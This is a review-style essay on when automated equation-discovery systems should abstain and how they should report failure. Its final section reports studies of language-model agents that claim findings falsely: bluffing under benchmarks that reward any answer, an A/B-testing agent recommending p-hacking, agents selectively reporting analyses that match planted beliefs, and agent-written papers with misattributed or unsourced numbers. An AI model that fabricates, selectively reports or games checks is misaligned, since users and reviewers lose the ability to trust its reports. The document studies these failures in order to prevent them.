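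Matched pairs of tasks provide a stricter test of abstention. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of office-type tasks for language-model agents. One task in each pair is sound, and the other differs by a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a contradictory instruction or a broken tool. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the sound task and declines the altered one. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models passed fewer than half. Models' ability to complete tasks was largely unrelated to their ability to abstain, so a discovery system with a stronger search will not necessarily be better at deciding when to abstain.

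For model discovery, a tester could pair each dataset with a copy that lacks one necessary variable, or keep the data and delete the true term from the library. The tester must then confirm that no adequate model remains, since another variable or a combination of terms can sometimes replace the missing one.

A benchmark can also give credit for abstaining well. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of agents doing scientific work, gives an agent up to 83.3 points out of 100 for declining to propose a hypothesis. To prevent agents from earning this credit by refusing everything, it requires them to engage with the finding, preserve the evidence they received, and show that they know the earlier research. If a wrong hypothesis scored 0 and a right one scored 100, an agent certain of the full abstention credit should propose a hypothesis only when it was more than 83.3% sure. Partial marks make the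 real threshold less clear.

### The case for always returning the best model

The best evidence that rough models are useful comes from control engineering. In model predictive control, a controller uses a model to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first step, measures the result and plans again. In *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics for model predictive control*, Kaiser, Kutz and Brunton (2017) fitted a linear model to the chaotic Lorenz system. The model predicted poorly, but a controller using it still brought the system to the chosen steady state. Each plan covered only 0.1 time units, so errors had little time to grow before the next measurement. *SINDy with Control* (2021) reports a similar result for a simulated epidemic. A linear model underestimated the effect of interventions, but the controller still brought infections below 5%, at a higher cost than with a better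 model. A discovery system that abstained because of poor predictions would have withheld both models, even though they were good enough for control.

This is a good argument against a single standard for every use. It does not show that a system needs no standard, because the researchers had to test the linear models as controllers to find out that they were useful. A discovery system can run that test and return the model for control alone. Frequent measurements also cannot undo every mistake. Kaiser and colleagues simulated HIV treatment, in which the patient can end up with either a successful immune response or a progressive infection. Stopping after long continuous treatment leads to progressive infection, even if the immune response was already established. A controller whose model lacked this behaviour might choose that schedule.

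**Users can judge candidate models for themselves.** Experts already read accuracy-complexity fronts. For *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), physicists ran PySR 25 times and compared the equations by accuracy, complexity and how consistently they reappeared. In a few cases they chose a different equation from the one PySR selected. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) finds that agents do not consistently pick the best law from their own candidates, so a system that withholds its candidates can withhold a good one.

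A system should therefore make the front available, but a front is hard to judge without knowing what the law ought to look like. For data on planetary orbits, Aldeia reports that the formula closest to Kepler's law, from all runs of all the programs tested, was

1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78,

where a measures the size of the orbit. Its R² was 1.00 to two decimals. Anyone who knows Kepler's law can see the mistake, because a hyperbolic tangent levels off and a planet's period keeps growing with its orbit. Someone looking for an unknown law would have no such warning. And if the next user is another program, nobody reads the front at all.

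**Thresholds are arbitrary.** CARTOGRAPH's verdicts on the drugs outside its library depended on its threshold, and a user could fairly ask why they should trust one threshold over another. L is often a guess too. Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, note that the penalty for refusing is hard to choose, so they fix the share of refusals instead. This suits a clinic that can send 20% of its cases to a specialist, but it works badly for discovery. If 50 of 100 datasets have no right answer and the system may refuse only 20, it must return at least 30 wrong models.

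Always returning a model amounts to setting the threshold at zero, which is right only if wrong models do no harm. *Removable Defects* describes the threshold as "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", so it should change with the stakes. The cut-off on a test score can then be set from a tolerable error rate. Null runs provide such a cut-off for a whole search. For the terms of an equation, *Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs via knockoff filters and multi-criteria trade-offs* (2026) adds decoy terms that have no real relationship with the system. Comparing the original terms with their decoys limits the expected share of false terms. Even with a limit of 10%, half the equations could be wrong if every equation has five terms and each wrong equation has one false term.

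The objection that a cautious system discards real discoveries can't be fully answered, because any test that stops wrong models will also stop some right ones. The A-Lab audit flagged four confirmed compounds, and a poor optimiser can make the true law appear to fit badly. A wrong model may be exposed later, but a discarded law goes unnoticed, so people will tend to underestimate how much they lose through caution. Some groups or fields may also lose more than others. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that refusing predictions can raise overall accuracy and still leave some demographic groups worse off. In model discovery, fields with noisy data, such as ecology, might receive most of the refusals.

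Chow's rule can favour returning an equation even when it is probably wrong. If testing an equation takes one experiment and a real discovery is worth 100 experiments, L is 0.01, and the system should return any equation with more than about a 1% chance of being right. This holds only if someone tests the equations. A laboratory that can run only ten tests a month needs the ten best candidates, and L would be much higher if it published the hundreds of others as findings.

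| Use of the model | Result if the model is wrong | Illustrative L | Return it if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a cheap experiment | One wasted experiment | 0.01 | 1% |
| Control with frequent measurements | A correction at the next step | 0.5 | 33% |
| Forecasts within the range of the data | Bad decisions until the error shows | 4 | 80% |
| Claims about mechanism, or action in untested conditions | Harm that may go unnoticed for years | 19 | 95% |

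The case for always answering is therefore strong for the first two uses but weak for the last. Most discovery programs aren't told how the reader will use the model, so they should request this information or state the use for which the model passed. Rabanser shows that an operator can also misuse abstention by manipulating a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny people a service. This is a reason to publish needless abstentions as well as errors.

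### What can replace an answer

A discovery system that declines to endorse a new equation can still give the user a simpler model, which may be adequate for now. Kaiser and colleagues suggest using a linear model after a sudden change in the system being modeled, until there are enough data for SINDy to find a nonlinear one. An established method is often better, because people already know where it fails. For bacterial growth, that could be the logistic equation with newly fitted constants.

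A system can also return a model for only part of the input range. The error bands that Cham and colleagues put around single equations were reliable within the training range but often failed beyond it, so returning those equations would have been reasonable only with a stated range. With several inputs, the range has to cover combinations of values. If all the warm flasks in the data had plenty of nutrients, a warm flask with few nutrients is outside the range, even though each value appears in the data separately.

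A system can also return the relation but claim less for it. *Minimum Description Length Unsupervisedly Separates Law-Grade from Statistical-Grade Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that had accepted 252 relations because they predicted held-out data. When the agent's developers graded the relations by how much they compressed the data, 86% turned out to be statistical regularities, not laws. Compression rises sharply only when the residuals are close to zero. A true law with noisy measurements would therefore probably get the lower grade, but that is a milder mistake than discarding it.

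Finally, the system can request more data. *OptScientist* (2026) describes an agent that considers at the end of each round whether it needs more hypotheses, variables or data, and starts another round if it does. Some systems run the experiments themselves, an approach that Ji and colleagues trace to work by Bongard and Lipson in 2007.

Chow's rule gives the value of such an experiment. Suppose that L is 4, p is 0.7, and one experiment would reveal for certain whether the model is right. Without the experiment, returning the model would score −0.5 on average, so the system should abstain and score 0. With it, the system would return the model only if it was right, and would score 0.7 on average. The experiment is therefore worth up to 0.7 of a right answer. At a p of 0.9, returning the model already scores 0.5 on average, and the experiment adds 0.4. Requesting data is most useful at the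 threshold, where p is 0.8, because returning the model and abstaining both score 0 on average and the experiment adds 0.8.

### A pipeline that keeps its original emulator

Hydrogen gas between the galaxies absorbs some of the light from distant quasars, leaving a series of dark lines in their spectra called the Lyman-alpha forest. The pattern of lines depends on cosmological quantities such as the density of matter. One detailed simulation of the forest takes about 90,000 node-hours on a supercomputer, so cosmologists use an emulator, a statistical model that interpolates between existing simulations. In *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman-α Forest Emulator*, Behmer, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to find equations for how one emulator's output depends on each of its 11 parameters.

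Cosmologists would use the equations to forecast how precisely a survey can measure each parameter. These forecasts depend on slopes, meaning how much the predicted pattern changes when a parameter changes. An equation can give accurate values but have the wrong slope. For the parameter that describes heating by black holes, the equation's average error at high resolution was only 0.38%, but its slope was typically wrong by 77%. Behmer and colleagues therefore test the slope directly by dividing the equation's slope by the emulator's at each of 48 scales, measuring how far each ratio is from 1, and taking the median. An equation passes if the median is below 0.25.

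When the pipeline combines the equations for several parameters, it chooses each one as follows.

1. It runs PySR and keeps the equations that use the parameter, have a nonzero slope and contain no constant larger than 100 in size.
2. If no equation qualifies, it repeats the search with a new random seed, for up to five attempts in all.
3. It tests the slopes of the qualifying equations, starting with the most accurate, and takes the first that passes.
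4. If none passes, it uses the original emulator for that parameter.

Because of the last step, the user loses little when the pipeline abstains. The equations approximate the emulator, so at best they match its output. Their advantage is that people can read them and transfer them to other software. If the emulator is worth 0.9 of a right equation and L is 4, an equation should replace it only when the probability that the equation is right is at least 4.9/5, or 0.98. The pipeline also abstains one parameter at a time, so the user keeps the good equations when one is bad.

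At one of the three cosmic epochs studied, nine of the 11 parameters passed. The other two, black-hole heating and the Hubble parameter, which describes how fast the universe expands, failed with every random seed and every limit on equation length that the team tried. Their effects on the pattern are either weak or can be imitated by other parameters. At the other two epochs, eight and six parameters passed.

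The threshold of 0.25 is a judgement. At the main epoch, the nine successful parameters had slope errors of at most 0.246 over five random seeds, and the other two had errors of at least 0.59, so any threshold between those values would have given the same verdicts. But at another epoch, the parameter for the tilt of the primordial spectrum failed with an error of 0.255. Behmer and colleagues report the measured errors beside the verdicts, so readers can see how close such a case was.

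Whether 0.25 is strict enough depends on the forecast. In a forecast for one parameter, the expected uncertainty is inversely proportional to the slope, so a slope 25% too small makes the uncertainty look 33% too large, and one 25% too large makes it look 20% too small. Such errors may be acceptable in a rough plan but not in a published limit. The test also compares slopes at only one setting of the parameters, and it measures agreement with the emulator, which has its own errors. Behmer and colleagues recommend the combined equations only for diagnosis. Their published tests of combinations involve only parameters that had passed, so those tests never used the fallback.

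Some of the early failures came from the search objective. In the main run, PySR minimised only the error in the values, and five parameters passed. Nine passed when the team added the error in the slopes to the objective, and the median time for a fit rose from 4.2 to 13.1 minutes. PySR could therefore have found adequate equations for four more parameters, so keeping the emulator for them would have been safe but unnecessary.

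## What a failure report should say

By the time a system abstains, its tests have usually produced useful information about the data, which the user loses if the system reports only that it failed. For example, when the true law is y = 2x + z, where z is an unmeasured variable that is +1 or −1 at random, the usefulness of the result depends heavily on what the system reports in place of a model.

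### Three reports on one dataset

An experimenter makes four separate runs at each of x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and keeps ten more runs as held-out data. The sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The spreadsheet also has a column for the run number, t. A program that may use every column, and always returns its best-scoring equation, might produce this:

> The law is y = 2.1x + 0.3 + 0.8 sin(1.3t) − 0.6 cos(2.2t) + … (18 terms in all). It explains 99% of the variance in the 20 runs.

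Eighteen fitted constants would explain about that much even though the run number has no effect. The typical residual is about 0.3, so a reader would expect similar errors in new runs. But if the 16 terms in t vary like random numbers in those runs, the typical error will be about 4. The reader may also waste time looking for whatever makes the system oscillate.

A more cautious program might print the same equation with a warning:

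> The law is y = 2.1x + 0.3 + 0.8 sin(1.3t) − 0.6 cos(2.2t) + … (18 terms in all). It explains 99% of the variance in the 20 runs. This model may contain errors. Please check important results.

After reading the warning, the reader still doesn't know which part of the equation to check, or how. The program would attach the same warning to a correct equation, so the warning isn't evidence that this one is wrong. A reader who took it seriously might throw out the whole equation, including the x term, which is nearly right.

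A failure report on the same data could read:

> No formula in x achieved the required typical error of less than 0.2 on the held-out runs. The best one, y = 2.05x, had a typical error of 1.0. Of the 30 pairs of runs at the same x, 15 differ in y by about 2, which is 20 times the standard deviation of the sensor noise, so no formula in x alone can have a typical error much below 1.0. The errors cluster near +1 and −1, so the likely cause is an unrecorded condition with two states. Ten more runs at x = 3, with the position of every switch and valve recorded, would test whether any of them matches the high and low readings.

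The reader can now make rough predictions, stop looking for better formulas in x, and run a decisive experiment. A switch that changes at random has a 1 in 512 chance of matching all ten readings, either exactly or in exact reverse. With five switches on record, the chance that at least one matches by luck is about 1 in 100. If one matches, the experimenter should then set it deliberately, because it may only change along with the real cause.

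### How people respond to warnings and abstentions

In several experiments, general warnings did little to change how people used a system's output. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who saw it trusted the chatbot slightly less than those who didn't, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but were about as sure that they were in the right.

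*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that pop-up warnings had no reliable effect in a study of 669 writers, even though the writers had to acknowledge them twice. Without a warning, 23% edited the paragraph an AI had written for them, and 58% preferred it to their own. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* reports that ChatGPT's standard caution failed in a randomised trial with 186 medical students, where it appeared beside diagnoses that contradicted the students' first answers.

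Warnings that do have an effect may reduce trust in right and wrong answers alike. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier work in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept an AI's answers but did not improve their accuracy.

Abstaining on specific questions changes behaviour more, though not always for the better. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients with breathing failure, which can have up to three causes at once. On the diagnoses that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians were 62% accurate without AI, 50% accurate when they saw its predictions, and 55% accurate when the system replaced those predictions with "the model defers to you". But with that message, they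 failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI.

One explanation is that when the AI reported nothing about a disease, they took this as a sign that the patient did not have it. Yet every clinician in that group had ticked a box confirming that the AI might or might not have judged the condition to be present. A failure report should therefore mark an unchecked cause as "not tested", because readers may take a blank as a negative result.

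Abstaining can also affect how people treat a system's later answers. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. For one group, the adviser gave no advice on two of the middle decisions, chosen at random. On the last two decisions, self-rated financial experts accepted its advice 53% of the time if it had abstained earlier and 38% if it had not. Among the other participants, acceptance was 68% with earlier abstention and 73% without, a difference that could be chance. All the advice was sound, so the experts did better by accepting more of it, but a system with worse advice might gain the same trust.

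None of these experiments involved equations. They give good reason to doubt that a general warning works, but they only indirectly support using a detailed failure report.

### The fields of the report

A fixed list of fields makes inconvenient information harder to leave out. *Best practice guidance for LMMs*, which covers the mixed-effects models used for grouped data, surveyed 163 researchers and reviewed 400 papers. It found no agreed standards and wide variation in how models were reported. The table shows nine completed fields for the example.

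| Field | Entry for the example | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can a formula in x predict y with a typical error below 0.2? | A model that fails for one use may be good enough for another |
| Search space | Powers, sines and exponentials of x, up to 12 symbols; run number excluded | The failure covers only formulas that the search could express |
| Candidates tried | 50,000, in one search | The more candidates, the better the best one looks by chance |
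| Standard set beforehand | Typical error below 0.2 on ten held-out runs | It shows that nobody moved the pass mark after seeing the result |
| Best model and how it failed | y = 2.05x, typical error 1.0 | It separates a near miss from a hopeless case |
| Null-run result | None of 99 searches on shuffled data fitted as well (p = 0.01) | It shows that x matters, although x is not enough |
| Causes ruled out | Sensor noise, which is too small; poor fitting or a missing term in x, since neither makes repeats disagree | Nobody has to repeat these checks |
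| Causes still open | An unrecorded two-state condition; inherent randomness; errors in setting x (not tested) | It keeps a likely cause from passing as an established one |
| Next measurement | Ten runs at x = 3 with every switch recorded and x measured independently | It gives the reader something to do |

The entry for causes ruled out should include the evidence for ruling them out. *The contributions of proficiency and semantics to the bilingual sentence superiority effect*, a study of reading, does this well. Its models produced convergence warnings, which the researchers traced to a term that varied too little between participants to estimate. They refitted the models with every available optimiser, and the coefficients that mattered for their conclusions agreed to at least three decimals. Removing the term also made almost no difference. This shows readers why the researchers kept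 their results despite the warnings.

Reports of successful searches should include most of these fields too. Fa and Culjak argue that a result is incomplete without the best attempt to falsify it, and that such attempts now take little effort because agents can make them. An agent's own statement of confidence can't replace an attempt to falsify the result.

### Including the best failed model

The report should include the best failed model because an expert may recognise a useful approximation in it, but people may use it as the answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small details in films. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult an AI whose answers were all wrong declined 3% of the time. When wrong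 answers cost money and the AI's suggestion appeared automatically, people declined 7% of the time, compared with 39% without AI.

Telling people that the system has abstained may not be enough if they can still see its answer. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. They used only images an AI was unsure about, and chose them so that the AI was right half the time.

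| What people saw with the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the AI | 58.4% |
| A notice that the AI had deferred to them | 61.9% |
| The notice and the AI's prediction | about 59% |

Showing the prediction cancelled most of the benefit of the notice. People tended to have difficulty with the same images as the AI, so those who saw a wrong prediction were often unsure themselves. The differences are small, and Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same pattern in every task, but the result is a reason for a failure report to give the diagnosis before the failed model.

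A report should put a rejected equation and the reason for its rejection on the same line, as in "y = 2.05x (rejected: typical error 1.0, limit 0.2)", so that anyone who copies one is likely to copy the other. In software, the field for the accepted model should stay empty and the rejected model should have its own field, so that a program that reads only the accepted field doesn't pick up the rejected model.

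It also helps to include a competing formula that fits the data about as well. In the example, the curve y = −0.11x² + 2.48x − 0.21 fits the 20 runs slightly better than the line y = 2.05x, but at x = 10 the line predicts about 20 and the curve about 14. A reader who sees both predictions is less likely to trust either formula beyond x = 4.

### Three meanings of a negative result

After a failed search, someone might conclude that no relation exists, that none was found in this library, or that these data cannot show one. Researchers often make the first claim when their evidence supports only one of the weaker ones. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated it as showing no effect, while 4% to 8% explicitly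 discussed the possibility that the study had missed an effect. The first figure may be somewhat high, because the researchers counted soft wording such as "similar" and coded the most revealing statement when an article had several. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found "no effect" wording in 84% of titles and 64% of abstracts, in a field where studies are often too small to detect the effects of interest.

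**"No relation exists."** A team cannot prove from data that an effect is exactly zero. It can show that any effect is too small to matter by deciding in advance what size would matter and checking that the whole confidence interval lies below it. Statistical significance is a poor guide to this. Of the two agents that analysed vitamin D and depression, one found a significant link and the other found none, but both intervals stayed within 0.07 points of zero for each extra 10 nmol/L, on a 27-point depression scale. If a change of less than half a point is unimportant, both analyses support the conclusion that no linear association is large enough to matter.

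The banner experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues gave a mixed result by this test. They had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect of interest. For the strongest warning, the interval for people's willingness to repair the conflict included improvements of at most 0.09, so a useful effect is unlikely. The interval for their belief that they were in the right included reductions of up to 0.20, so a useful effect remains possible.

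**"No law was found in this library."** To support this claim, the report needs a record of the search space and evidence that the search would have found a law if the library had contained one. The team can generate data from known laws, with the same inputs and noise as the real data, and run the whole search on them. Suppose the library had a 50% chance of containing the law before the search, and the search never accepts a false one. If the search recovers 90% of the known laws, its failure on the real data lowers that chance to 9%. If it recovers only 30%, the chance is still 41%.

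A report that says **"these data cannot show a law"** needs evidence that the search would have missed even a true law. With 20 readings, a standard test of one input misses a true correlation of 0.3 about three times in four, and detecting it 80% of the time takes about 85 readings. To get the same evidence for a whole search, the team can run it on data simulated from known laws. This supports the claim if the search misses most of those laws at the present sample size but finds them with more or cleaner data.

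In the example with y = 2x + z, the first statement is false, because x explains about 89% of the variance. The second is true but could prompt someone to enlarge the library, which would not help. The third is the right one when a formula must meet the standard of 0.2, because the repeats show that x alone does not contain enough information.

### What recorded failures are worth to later searches

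Repeated tries can produce a false law even when each try is in a different laboratory. If 20 laboratories search data that contain no law, and each has a 5% chance of accepting a false one, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If laboratories publish only their successes, the next researcher may find one report in favour and none against. With the other 19 reports available, the researcher could see that one success in 20 is about what chance would produce.

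*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that AI systems for science make this problem worse because they learn from a literature that lacks null results. For example, early psychology papers supported "ego depletion", the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. A large replication in 2016 found little support for this. A system that retrieved only the early papers could propose new treatments based on ego depletion, with real citations and no invented facts.

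Chauhan measures the distortion with a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. The gap is about 0.56 for psychology (0.92 − 0.36), 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, though Chauhan describes all three as order-of-magnitude estimates. The 0.36 is the share of 100 psychology studies that other researchers could replicate, and a replication can fail even when the effect is real.

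The paper's headline figure, that an AI system can amplify the distortion 2.18 times, is weaker still. It is the product of 1.4 for retrieving papers, 1.3 for summarising them and 1.2 for evaluating the result. Chauhan chose these multipliers with related studies in mind but did not measure them in any working system. The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, which rules out finding that a system reduces the distortion. Elsewhere the paper uses the same name for a different figure, 1.22, which is 2.18 multiplied by the psychology gap. The argument that missing failures mislead later searches is sound without these numbers.

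Chauhan proposes machine-readable databases of null results, with each entry listing the hypothesis, protocol, outcome, effect size, confidence interval and origin. A report of a failed equation search would also need to include the search space, the number of candidates and the fitting method. Without the fitting method, a record of rejected equations could lead later searches to skip the correct one, since poor fitting can make a good equation score badly, as it did in LLM-SR. Someone with a better optimiser would also need the fitting method to decide which rejected equations to try again.

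## Why language-model agents claim success and how to get them to report failure

A failure report helps only if the system writes one when its search has failed, but language-model agents sometimes announce a finding instead. Developers' tests and training methods, the scientific literature and users all make this more likely.

### Tests and training that reward an answer

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or no answer. Under Chow's rule, an agent should therefore always answer, even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. *Unsatz* creates this incentive in model discovery by counting an empty submission as a failure.

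*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews ten influential evaluations and argues that giving no credit for expressing uncertainty rewards bluffing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight evaluations graded this way, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in software. Developers care about these scores. Google, for example, published results on several of the tests when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Language models often do the grading, and they sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

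Developers also train language models on human ratings. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The reward model learns this preference, so a plausible but made-up answer can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

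In their published rules, the developers ask for the opposite. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to report that it can't see a way to do a task as specified, and calls this much better than getting around a standard or safeguard. It also asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks no answer above a wrong answer, even a hedged one. These documents describe what the developers want, which is weak evidence of what their models do.

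### A literature and users that favour findings

Models learn from a scientific literature that is short of null results. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' hypotheses have the same bias. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, and asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses about it. Scientists had proposed a null hypothesis, which predicts that an effect is absent, in only 0.8% of the papers, and every model proposed one much less often. For 90.6% of the papers with a null hypothesis, no model proposed one.

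Bao and colleagues also asked the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate five hypotheses that models had generated from their own paper. After excluding careless responses, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. Language models that rated hypotheses on the same scale agreed only weakly with the scientists (no correlation was above 0.35). The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the models rated almost everything as acceptable. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 on a nine-point scale. A system that relies on one language model to check another's findings may therefore reject too few of them.

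The survey covers the ideas that models propose, not how they analyze data, so a model that seldom predicts a null result might still report one when the data show it. The survey also weakens the case that training on human ratings makes null predictions rare, because base models, which have not had that training, did not consistently propose more null results than the finished models.

Users can also pressure an agent to claim success. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps people at Meta analyse A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different groups. One user asked it whether the new version's effect was statistically significant in any 7-day period. Another wanted a valid reason to remove a date that was preventing significance. In some sessions, the agent itself recommended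 p-hacking (trying different analyses until one is significant), for example by removing readings from unfavourable days.

Every extra period searched is another chance of a false finding. Such a search would once have taken an analyst hours, but the agent finishes it in seconds.

### Error, selective reporting and fabrication

A report can be false because of an honest error, selective reporting or fabrication. In an honest error, the agent accurately describes what it did, but it chose an unsuitable method or misread the result. In selective reporting, the reported result is real, but the agent leaves out less favourable results or gives them too little weight. In fabrication, the agent reports a result that no analysis produced. These terms describe how the report relates to the work, not the agent's intentions, which nobody can observe.

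Fabrication and selective reporting need different checks. Rerunning the agent's code would expose a fabricated number but reproduce a selectively reported one. Repeating the whole analysis on shuffled data would show how easily the agent finds a favourable result by chance.

### Eleven datasets and their shuffled copies

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's conclusions depend on the data. They gave 11 datasets from published research, each with a yes-or-no question, to GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes) and explained its reasoning.

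For each dataset, they ran the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times on data with every column shuffled separately. This is a severe kind of null run because it destroys the relations among the inputs as well as their relation to the outcome. Every run in both conditions included one of five changes that should not affect a careful analyst: extra irrelevant columns, anonymous column names, swapped column names, an opening statement that the answer was surely yes, or one that it was surely no.

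They then applied two checks. A dataset passes the Yes check if the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The Overlap check compares the distribution of answers on the real data, f(x), with the distribution on the shuffled data, g(x), by measuring the area that the two curves share:

∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx.

The area is 0 if the two sets of answers are completely separate and 1 if their distributions are identical. A dataset passes if the area is below 0.2.

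| Question | Average answer, shuffled data | Average answer, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a teacher's beauty affect student ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do modern humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how fast chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.07 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.05 | Both |
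| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect who wins monkey contests? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simpler page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.68 | Neither |
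| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on others vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.84 | Neither |

The agent usually recognised noise. For every dataset, its average answer on shuffled data was between 7 and 32, well on the "no" side. For the five datasets that failed both checks, its average answer on the real data was also no, so it did not claim a finding in most runs. Relying on one run is risky because every dataset produced at least one yes, so a user who ran the agent once could have received a positive finding on any of the 11 questions.

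On the schools dataset, the agent's answers leaned towards yes but were not clearly separated from its answers on noise. Its average still rose from 17 to 56 when it saw the real data, so it was responding to something in them. The distributions overlapped because its answers on the real data varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20. The limit of 0.2 is a choice, and the dataset would have passed at 0.3. The mortgage dataset did pass, but its average was just above 50 and the verdict took about 100 runs to stabilise, whereas five to ten runs were enough for eight of the datasets.

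Rewolinski and colleagues also found at least one of two faults in most of the runs where the agent answered yes on shuffled data. One was misreading a p-value, which is an honest error. In a run on extramarital affairs, the agent found that 24.7% of people with children had had an affair, compared with 25.7% of those without. Its two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, so chance could easily explain the difference. The agent still answered 80 and wrote that the data supported a link.

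The other fault is relying on the most favourable test. In one run, the agent fitted several models to the shuffled chimpanzee data. One showed a significant effect of sex (p = 0.012) but not of age or help, and an ordinary regression showed no significant effects. The agent answered 60, a weak yes. Its explanation mentioned the unfavourable results, so a careful reader could have discounted the answer, but a program that read only the score would have missed them.

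Stated confidence was a poor guide to these problems. A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how many of 100 reasonable repeats would give a more positive answer. The rank correlation between its estimates and the actual share of more positive runs was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. Because the estimates were less informative when there was nothing to find, a discovery system should not use such estimates to decide whether to abstain.

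Human analysts are inconsistent too. On the red-card question, the answer was yes in 76% of 29 human analyses and 86% of the agent's, and the human conclusions were more evenly spread.

### Opposite beliefs, opposite findings

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) studied selective reporting by giving agents opposite beliefs about four disputed questions: immigration and support for the welfare state, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question, 20 agents received a short paragraph stating one belief and 20 received one stating the opposite. All of them had the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously, and none was asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

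On immigration, the average estimates of the two groups of agents differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap between human researchers with opposing views on the same data. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove the link between immigration and attitudes, the agents' estimates still differed by 0.008. Choices of analysis alone can therefore produce a gap about 40% as large as the one on the real data.

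In the agents' logs, the two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, then diverged as the groups reacted differently to similar evidence. When a simple regression gave a small negative effect, an agent with the anti-immigration belief treated it as a finding. An agent with the pro-immigration belief attributed a similar result to differences between countries and added controls for them. The gap widened again when the agents chose which model to report.

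Review did not solve the problem. Another AI passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and a majority of three human experts passed 31 of the 40 they examined (78%). The reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen model, not the other 99 models, so they could not detect the selection. The human reviewers also often disagreed, which makes a pass weaker evidence that the analysis was sound. In model discovery, if a user tells an agent which mechanism to expect, the agent may report that mechanism with statistics that look respectable.

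### Real numbers in the wrong place

When agents write papers, they often report numbers that their own files do not support. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. To find out what was wrong, human annotators took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and tried to trace each one to a result in the agent's files.

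| What the annotators found | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The right result | 158 |
| The same value, but belonging to a different result | 47 |
| No source in the files | 6 |
| A setting or extraction error, not a reported result | 45 |

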